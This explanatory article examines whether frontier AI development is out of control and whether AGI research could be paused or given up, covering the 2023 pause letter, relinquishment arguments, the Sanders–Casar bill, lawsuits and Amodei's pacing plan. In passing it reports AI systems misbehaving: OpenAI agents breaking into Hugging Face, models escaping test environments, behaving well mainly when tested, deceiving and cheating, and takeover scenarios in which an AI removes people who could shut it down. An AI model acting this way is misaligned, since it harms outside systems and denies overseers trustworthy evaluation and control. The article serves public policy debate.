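# Is AI development out of control, and could AGI research be given up?

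## What "out of control" and "relinquishment" mean

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States and several developers in China. Many of these companies' leaders are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual work. Some aim further, for superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of that work.

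Critics have said since at least 2023 that this competition is out of control. In September 2026 the heads of several of the companies partly agreed and asked for a slower pace. Others want researchers to give up AGI altogether. An older word for this is relinquishment, which means deliberately and permanently giving up a line of research because of its dangers. Both expressions are loose. People use "out of control" for at least three different complaints, and proposals to "stop" range from holding a product back for a few weeks to never building it.

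### How a frontier model reaches the public

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of building a model, which often overlap. Developers first collect and filter a huge body of text, images and other material. In pretraining, the model learns from this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to tell what a user wants. Developers then train it further by showing it good examples, or by rewarding it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, as with mathematics and code. They alternate training and testing until the model meets their specification. Finally, they combine it with other software, such as a chat window and filters against harmful requests. They often also add code that makes it an agent, a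 system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

Companies can use a new model internally before they release it to the public. This complicates pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before it goes into use. The research non-profit METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), pointed out that testing before sale suits cars and children's toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. A frontier model can do damage while it is still inside the company, for instance if somebody steals it or it reaches outside systems during a test.

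OpenAI resumed large-scale training for future versions of GPT-6 Astra six days before it released Astra itself. Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In July 2026, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused certain training for two weeks, resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held some larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. It restarted large-scale training on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities open only to a group of testers.

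After release, developers monitor and update the model, and also use it to build the next one. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The announcement suggests that such use normally begins immediately.

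### Three complaints under one phrase

One complaint is that models come out faster than anyone can test them. Joe Benton, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said in a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail in September 2026 that at the present pace "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them." Establishing this would take more than a count of releases. One would need to know how long an adequate evaluation takes, how long the developers allowed for it, and whether dangerous behaviour turned up later that a longer test would have caught. The problem may also be the tests themselves rather than the time allowed for them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well mainly when it is being tested, another month of the same tests would reveal little.

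Another complaint is that no company or government can stop the process alone. Business Standard explained in September that a slowdown may be rational if every major developer joins it, but hard for one company to sustain if it thinks a rival is still accelerating. There is some evidence of what happens when a company holds back, including how rivals respond, how much ground it loses, and whether the loss drives it back into the race. OpenAI said that a pause in September 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, and it rolled the promise back in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But these are the companies' own accounts, and a company that would rather not stop has a reason to say it can't. Mark Zuckerberg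 of Meta rejects the premise, arguing that each developer should set its own pace because liability for harm already gives it a strong incentive to be careful. Even if no company can stop alone, all of them might stop together, or a government might stop them.

Another meaning of "out of control" is that AI is "going rogue", or acting against its developers' instructions. Showing this requires logs of what the developers told a system and what it then did. It also requires ruling out a criminal using a model that followed instructions, or a badly set up test, since those are different problems. It matters how often such incidents happen, how severe they are, and how long they take to notice. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in the summer of 2026 in which models got into outside systems during tests, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only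 a week after it happened.

Any one of these complaints can be true while the others are false. Companies could release perfectly obedient systems too fast to test them, and a single company with no rivals could build a disobedient one. Better tests or more time would address the first complaint, agreements or laws the second, and technical work, or not building the system, the third. Another worry, which fits none of these complaints neatly, is that people could lose control of an AI that never disobeys them. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, as writing on 30 November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match what people intend, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

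### Degrees of restraint

The mildest form of restraint is delaying a release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Astra came out "a certain number of weeks" late. Research can continue during the delay, as can training of the next model.

Pacing goes further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the word to mean slowing the growth of capabilities so that companies have time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators have time to confirm that they have done so. Amodei (2026) says explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. The distinction is easily lost. Three days after the essay appeared, a Reuters explainer published by BNN Bloomberg, *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), opened by saying that the heads of the leading companies had called for a pause.

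A pause is a temporary halt to training, research or release, with a date or a condition for resuming. It can cover a whole industry or only some of one company's work. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume.

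A moratorium on AGI would bar everyone from building one kind of system, usually until some condition is met, and leave other AI alone. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a demand for a moratorium on frontier AI in general. A 2025 statement sought a similar prohibition on superintelligence until the work has public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

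Relinquishment means giving up research with no condition for resuming it. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, made the case for it in 2000. Fewer people argue for it in the recent debate than the tone suggests. In *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, begs frontier developers to stop, though he would keep specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. But he also writes that developers must have clear evidence of safety before they build systems that rapidly improve themselves, so even he leaves open the possibility of resuming.

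One of these degrees can be feasible when the next is not, mainly because each step up requires more people to agree and to keep agreeing. OpenAI could delay Astra on its own. Pacing across an industry requires competitors to coordinate, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A worldwide pause requires developers in rival states to agree, and some way of checking on them. Relinquishment would have to outlast changes of government and, probably, falling computing costs. Stricter policies are not harder in every respect, though, since a flat ban on training runs above a certain size might be easier to check than a promise to go slowly.

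It is also hard to define what a moratorium on AGI would forbid. At Astra's launch, Brockman said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." That same month, according to Reuters, researchers were warning that AGI could arrive in as few as three years. If Brockman is right, it is too late to give up AGI research, and a moratorium would have to withdraw AGI itself. A workable ban would need a threshold that both camps could measure, such as the computing power used in a training run or a score on a test of dangerous abilities.

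Amodei rejects a halt to the whole field but accepts pauses for particular models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that developers must slow down. In the same essay he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which is effectively a pause for that model. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he would also let regulators block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He opposes a general halt on the grounds that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that safe development is possible. Only the first reason has much to do with feasibility, and it is an argument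 only against stopping unilaterally. The other two would apply equally to a halt that everyone could be relied on to honour.

### The open letter of March 2023

The phrase "out-of-control race" entered the debate with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories wrote that AI companies were racing to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. That sentence combines two complaints, one about competition between companies and one about the machines.

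The signatories asked every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that made the systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors would police them. The signatories did not want AI development in general to stop. As precedents, they cited restraint over human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics.

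The institute counts 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio all signed. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Within days, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause.

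No pause followed. Gizmodo (2023) found that, over the six months, OpenAI had gone on to newer models while Meta and Amazon moved resources into the race, and it likened the supposed pause to "a firing gun". But Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with helping to make deep fears about AI respectable. Voters told pollsters they were concerned, the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from companies, and Britain called a summit on frontier AI for November. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, thought the commitments "not nearly up to the task", but by then he was talking about slowing AI down rather than a six-month pause. He also said that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments can slow releases when they want to. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, Max Tegmark, the institute's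 co-founder, still wanted a pause but considered the letter a success because it had brought the worry into the mainstream.

The investor Reid Hoffman accused the signatories of "virtue signaling" that hurt their credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Others said the signatories had exaggerated what the models of the day could do. Amodei later objected that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because there was not much to do with the time. In his view, the models of 2023 could not yet act coherently as agents and could barely deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little from them about how such systems go wrong. He thinks researchers can learn much more about this from the models of 2026.

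The letter's failure shows that a public request, with no penalty for ignoring it, did not stop companies in 2023. It is much weaker evidence about a legally enforced pause, because no government adopted the moratorium that the signatories had named as their fallback.

### Calls for restraint, 2000 to November 2026

The early calls came mostly from researchers and campaigners. By 2026 many came from the people who run the companies.

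- April 2000: Bill Joy argues in *Wired* for relinquishing the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.
- July 2015: AI and robotics researchers sign an open letter for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.
- January 2017: The Asilomar AI Principles urge developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.
- April 2018: OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first.
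- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Researchers and company heads declare the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, without asking anyone to stop.
- October 2023: The youth group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute publish a joint letter for the licensing of AI in the United States.
- Autumn 2025: The statement on superintelligence seeks a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
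- March 2026: The Pro-Human AI Declaration demands AI that serves people rather than replaces them.
- June 2026: Amodei proposes mandatory testing of frontier models, on the pattern of aviation regulation.
- July 2026: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body that would test models before release and could coordinate a slowdown.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his plan for pacing, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis back him.
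- 24 September 2026: Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomes calls by world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, and asks for practical measures.
- 18 November 2026: Ralston pleads with frontier developers to stop.
- Late November 2026: Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari calls for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.
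- 30 November 2026: Amodei asks Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use their latest models to train successors.
- 30 November 2026: Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

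## The case for giving up AGI research

Bill Joy made his case for relinquishment in *Wired* while he was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded. He wrote as much about genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) as about intelligent machines. He feared self-replication in all three.

### Joy's argument

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, pointed out that a bomb goes off once, but an organism or machine that copies itself can multiply from a single specimen, so one laboratory accident might be enough to cause a catastrophe. His worst case was "gray goo", microscopic machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, with limited success by his own account, and he didn't expect engineers to do better with something this dangerous.

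Joy then considered who could cause such a disaster deliberately. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large facilities. He thought the new technologies would need none of these, so individuals and small groups could do enormous harm if they knew how. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Government laboratories had developed most of the earlier weapons, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit and in competition with one another.

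Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level machines by about 2030, with self-copying robots soon afterwards. As one possible outcome, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction that robot industries would bid up the price of energy, matter and space until humans could not afford to live. He also cited a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In Kaczynski's scenario, people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, and eventually society is so complicated that switching the machines off would be suicide, even though no machine has rebelled. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage.

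These dangers justify relinquishment only if nothing milder would work. Joy rejected emigration into space because it would abandon most of humanity, and the emigrants might take the problem with them. He also rejected technological shields. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, proposed protective nanomachines as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that they might attack the biosphere themselves. He believed defences in general would come too late and be as dangerous to develop as the technologies they were meant to stop. Waiting to ban the finished products wouldn't help either, because once an idea has been copied, nobody can recall it. Joy concluded that the only realistic course left was to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

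He thought this was possible because the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and treaties against biological and chemical weapons had followed. But he expected inspectors to struggle wherever forbidden work looked like legitimate work. Commercial technologies would need checks on an unprecedented scale, which would sacrifice some privacy and trade secrecy. Scientists would have to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

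Some of Joy's forecasts have proved wrong. He considered a breakthrough to general-purpose molecular assemblers "quite likely" within twenty years, and it has not come. His point about small groups also fits frontier AI poorly, at least for now. Training a model like Astra takes a vast stock of chips, so it looks more like building an atomic bomb in 1945 than making a virus in a garage. That should make relinquishment easier to police than Joy feared. But copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time. By Joy's reasoning, then, research should stop before anyone trains the dangerous system.

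### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think the builder doesn't matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human will die. Unlike Joy's argument, theirs does not depend on malicious individuals.

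Developers create an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by writing goals into it, and nobody can reliably read its goals off those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on long, difficult tasks to favour systems that pursue objectives stubbornly and get round obstacles, since those systems succeed more often. But a system's objectives only have to produce good results during training, so they may not be the ones the developers intended.

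Their main analogy is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Humans ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and once they had the technology they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A superintelligence would similarly acquire preferences that nobody chose, and the mismatch might show only when it had options it lacked in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a world full of thriving people would best satisfy very few such preferences. Even without hating anyone, the system would have uses for the energy and materials that people live on, and reason to remove people who might switch it off or build a rival. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they expect it to, just as a novice playing a strong chess program can predict the result without being able to predict the program's moves.

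Supporters of giving up AGI research also believe that developers get only one real attempt. Developers can test a weak system that could not take over if it tried, but they can't safely test whether a system that could take over will refrain. If that test failed, nobody would be left to learn from the failure, as rocket engineers did when their rockets blew up.

This reasoning applies to any developer. A scrupulous company or a democratic government would use the same methods and understand the result no better, so it would gain nothing by beating a rival. A government that believed this would want to stop for its own sake, so a treaty would mainly have to guard against the governments and companies that didn't believe it.

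### Does experience with weaker systems carry over?

The argument depends most on the claim that there is only one attempt. Suppose training does give models aims that nobody intended. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something their developer had not wanted. If researchers can study such faults in weak systems, and the remedies still work in strong ones, unintended aims are only a hard engineering problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the remedies to fail at roughly the point where a system becomes able to defeat humanity.

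Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously, disputed this step in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must get alignment right the first time a system could take over, but argued that they can still learn a great deal beforehand from failures in systems that couldn't. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because AI companies can at least try to check what goals a system has learned and retrain it if they are wrong, while nothing in evolution did either for early humans.

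But an AI company can only correct problems it notices, and if a model can recognise tests, a fix might only teach it to behave while somebody is watching. The speed of progress also matters, because developers will have many chances to find and fix mistakes if ten years pass between an AI that can do a researcher's job and one that could defeat a government, but hardly any if AI does most of the research and the gap is a few months.

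The premise is plausible, but nobody has established it, and the book's title is much more certain than the evidence justifies. But a ban doesn't require certainty. Amodei suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, and governments prohibit products over far smaller risks to far fewer people.

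The doubt seriously weakens the claim that it makes no difference who builds the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one 40%. The careful developer then has a reason to build it first, and so does any developer that wrongly thinks itself careful. That reason disappears only if the risk is about the same whoever builds it. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and the book is about whether it is.

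### A ban that scientists and the public could lift

People could sign the Statement on Superintelligence without believing that catastrophe is certain. The statement, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

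The early signatories had little else in common. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in AI, signed alongside Steve Wozniak and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people have since added their names. The signatures show that the demand appeals to people across political lines, but they aren't evidence that the machines are dangerous, since most signatories have no special knowledge of AI.

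The conditions shift the burden of proof to developers. At present, objectors have to show that a system is dangerous, but under the Statement developers would have to persuade most scientists that it was safe. The public condition is separate, so voters could refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe, perhaps because they didn't want to lose their work or their say in how things are run. But the institute left open who would declare that a consensus existed and how broad it would have to be. Researchers might also be unable to reach a consensus without experimenting on systems close to the banned ones.

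The Statement's wording does not restrict AGI, so a company could build an AI that matched capable people and stop there. But such an AI could presumably do AI research, and might help produce a superintelligence before any scientific body had convened. An effective ban on superintelligence might have to start earlier, with AGI or with AI systems that improve themselves.

### Is AGI inevitable?

Even people who accept all this often say that somebody will build AGI whatever anyone else does. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, challenged this belief in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She had noticed that people who feared extinction from AI would discuss very ambitious plans for controlling a superintelligence, yet dismiss slowing its development as unrealistic.

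Grace pointed out that societies often leave valuable technologies, such as human cloning, undeveloped or develop them very slowly because of ethics, regulation or public dislike. An economic incentive doesn't make a technology inevitable, and the incentive to build AGI is itself doubtful, because an AI that kills its owners is worth nothing to them. People who race to build AGI must either think the danger is small or expect somebody else to build it anyway, and evidence and argument can change both beliefs.

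She also questioned the comparison with an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains power over the loser. If the winner dies too, neither side gains by racing, and Grace called this a suicide race. In a mixed case, a careful developer might survive where a careless one would not. Even then, hurrying leaves the careful developer less time to be careful and encourages everyone else to hurry. Whether racing is sensible depends on the size of these effects, which people who invoke an arms race seldom estimate.

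She also didn't think that slowing AI down required a world government or persuading every researcher. Funders can put their money elsewhere, researchers can decline certain projects or withhold some results, and governments can regulate. Each of these steps might delay AI development somewhat.

This is a good reply to fatalism, but it supports delaying AGI better than giving it up. A few months' delay can be useful even if some developers ignore it. Giving up AGI for good fails if one capable developer carries on, and the small measures Grace lists would not together prevent that. Judging whether AGI could be given up therefore requires looking at how well other restraints have held and whether anyone could enforce this one.

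### Keeping narrow AI

Giving up AGI research would be a smaller sacrifice if people could have most of the benefits of AI without AGI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that they could. He sees the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy (the ability to act on their own), and he would let developers build powerful tools that lack at least one of these. The favourite example is AlphaFold, which is extremely useful to biologists but can't plan anything.

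AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can produce a major scientific benefit. It is much less clear whether specialised systems could produce *most* of the benefits people expect from AI, and nobody has measured it. AlphaFold had a well-defined problem and decades of experimental results to learn from. Many problems in medicine or engineering have neither. The assistants that companies now sell for programming or research also get much of their usefulness from broad training.

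The line between tools and general agents is also hard to draw. Developers can turn a language model into an agent without retraining it, by giving it tools and a memory, and they can connect several narrow programs into something fairly general. They have commercial reasons to do both. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act on their own will tend to outperform systems that only advise, partly because they can choose what to investigate next and don't wait for a person to approve each step. A law that allowed tools would therefore have to stop their owners from converting them.

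Narrow systems aren't necessarily safe either. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in 2025 that they had designed working viruses with Evo, a model specialised in genomes. Their viruses infect only bacteria, but a ban on general AI would not stop other people from using the same method to do harm.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

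The definition changed within the month. An early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would ban AGI, and perhaps models already on sale. Their press release for the bill's introduction on 23 September, which Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. An AI could do that without being better than people at most things.

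The main provisions are:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** Nobody could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute it, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) explains.
- **A temporary pause on advanced AI.** It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. After that, companies would need federal approval for new advanced models.
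- **Powers over existing systems.** The department could have a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or shut down.
- **Penalties.** Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors liken to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate.
- **Foreign policy.** The United States would seek international agreements, and use measures such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

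The pause would apply to systems that took more than 10^25 operations to train (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that, so the bill would cover even models of GPT-4's generation, which are far less capable than Astra. The threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

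The ban is stricter than the 2025 Statement because no scientific consensus would lift it, but a later majority in Congress could still repeal this "permanent" ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

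The Senate and House versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were both still in committee in November. The sponsors had urged their fellow Democrats to make the bill a priority if the party won both chambers in that month's elections, and Landes reports that it did. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, since unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The day before the bill appeared, he told the United Nations that he would not stifle the technology.

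Casar renewed his demand on 30 November in response to Amodei's second essay on pacing. The same day, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, gave a more technical reason for preferring a halt (Common Dreams, 2026). They argued that regulators who approve models one at a time have to judge what each model might do, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Companies might therefore continue much as before, but with official approval.

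### The lawsuit

Four non-profit groups have tried the courts instead. On 12 November 2026, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in California state court (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying models more advanced than their current best, or from using AI to build stronger models autonomously, according to *Правозащитники потребовали через суд остановить разработку продвинутого ИИ*, a summary of the American coverage by the Russian trade outlet Sostav. People could still use the existing products.

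The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. They quote executives who have predicted catastrophe, and they cite a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which most of the models tested would, in a simulation, take actions that could have led to a person's death. They also object that the companies treat development as inevitable, which they say no other industry may do with unsafe products.

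An executive's prediction that AI might kill everyone is embarrassing in court, but it doesn't prove that a particular company's next model is likely to harm anyone. To sue under the unfair-practices law, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, a requirement since 2004. The state's supreme court made this easier for campaigning groups in 2023, when it accepted that an organisation may qualify by spending its own resources to counter the practice. Even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants.

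State governments are making narrower demands. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. They also want the court to stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

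## The case for slowing down without stopping

The heads of several companies in those lawsuits say they want AI to advance more slowly but not to stop. Dario Amodei has made the most detailed case for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, and in a second part that followed in November. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the leaders of OpenAI have proposed their own versions. The proposals differ mostly over who would set the pace and how to measure it.

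### Why slow down now?

Amodei judges any slowdown by what researchers could do with the extra time, so he saw little point in the pause proposed in 2023. He compares studying the dangers of that year's models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive people, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can now observe many of the faults they need to fix.

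That makes a slowdown useful, but the urgency comes from two developments in 2026. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies are using AI to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. It did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This assumes that alignment doesn't improve while capabilities grow, which is what he wants a slowdown to prevent.

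OpenAI's experience only partly supports Amodei's explanation for the acceleration. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported that the company's pretraining results had improved much faster in 2026. He attributed this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He thinks AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. So the runaway that Amodei fears was still mostly a prediction at OpenAI.

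Amodei believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants companies to use the time to operate more carefully, test models for longer and improve interpretability, the science of working out what happens inside a model. But a company that delayed training its next model while its whole staff kept improving capabilities would gain little safety.

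### Why Amodei would not stop

Amodei's case against stopping rests on his view that developers can influence the chance of disaster, which some people imagine is fixed, as in a roll of dice. He thinks it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can be made "very small". If so, a permanent halt would give up cures for diseases and many other benefits to avoid a danger that careful work could mostly remove.

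He also believes that a careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company, and presumes the answer is no.

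The two sides also disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would go as slowly as he could without losing the race.

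Pacing makes sense if Amodei is right that a year or two would achieve a lot, but if Lifland is right, it mainly postpones the danger. Nobody has aligned a superintelligence, so both estimates rest mainly on judgement about how the research is going.

### Three steps, then five principles

The September plan had three steps. In the first, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in this way. Amodei considers this step essential because a company that promises to go slowly needs to be able to prove to its rivals that it is doing so. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for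 anyone else.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this is legally difficult, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, so Amodei wanted government support. But Sam Altman said in September that companies could start without new legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI had already begun writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that a piece of work is safe, before large training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable.

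The last step was for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports.

By November Amodei wanted Congress to make the central parts compulsory. He proposed five principles for a law, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
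2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, or its training and internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law would slow the frontier directly. It could cap the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities, or stop them from training and deploying models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards had improved.

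For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers thresholds set by a regulator. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can check a cap by counting chips and hours, whereas thresholds depend on case-by-case judgements that Lifland's colleagues Westover and Sheffield consider unreliable. But a cap would also restrict harmless research, and it would have to keep falling as researchers learned to do more with each chip. Thresholds are the better design if the tests work, but a crude cap may restrain companies more while the tests are poor.

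Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

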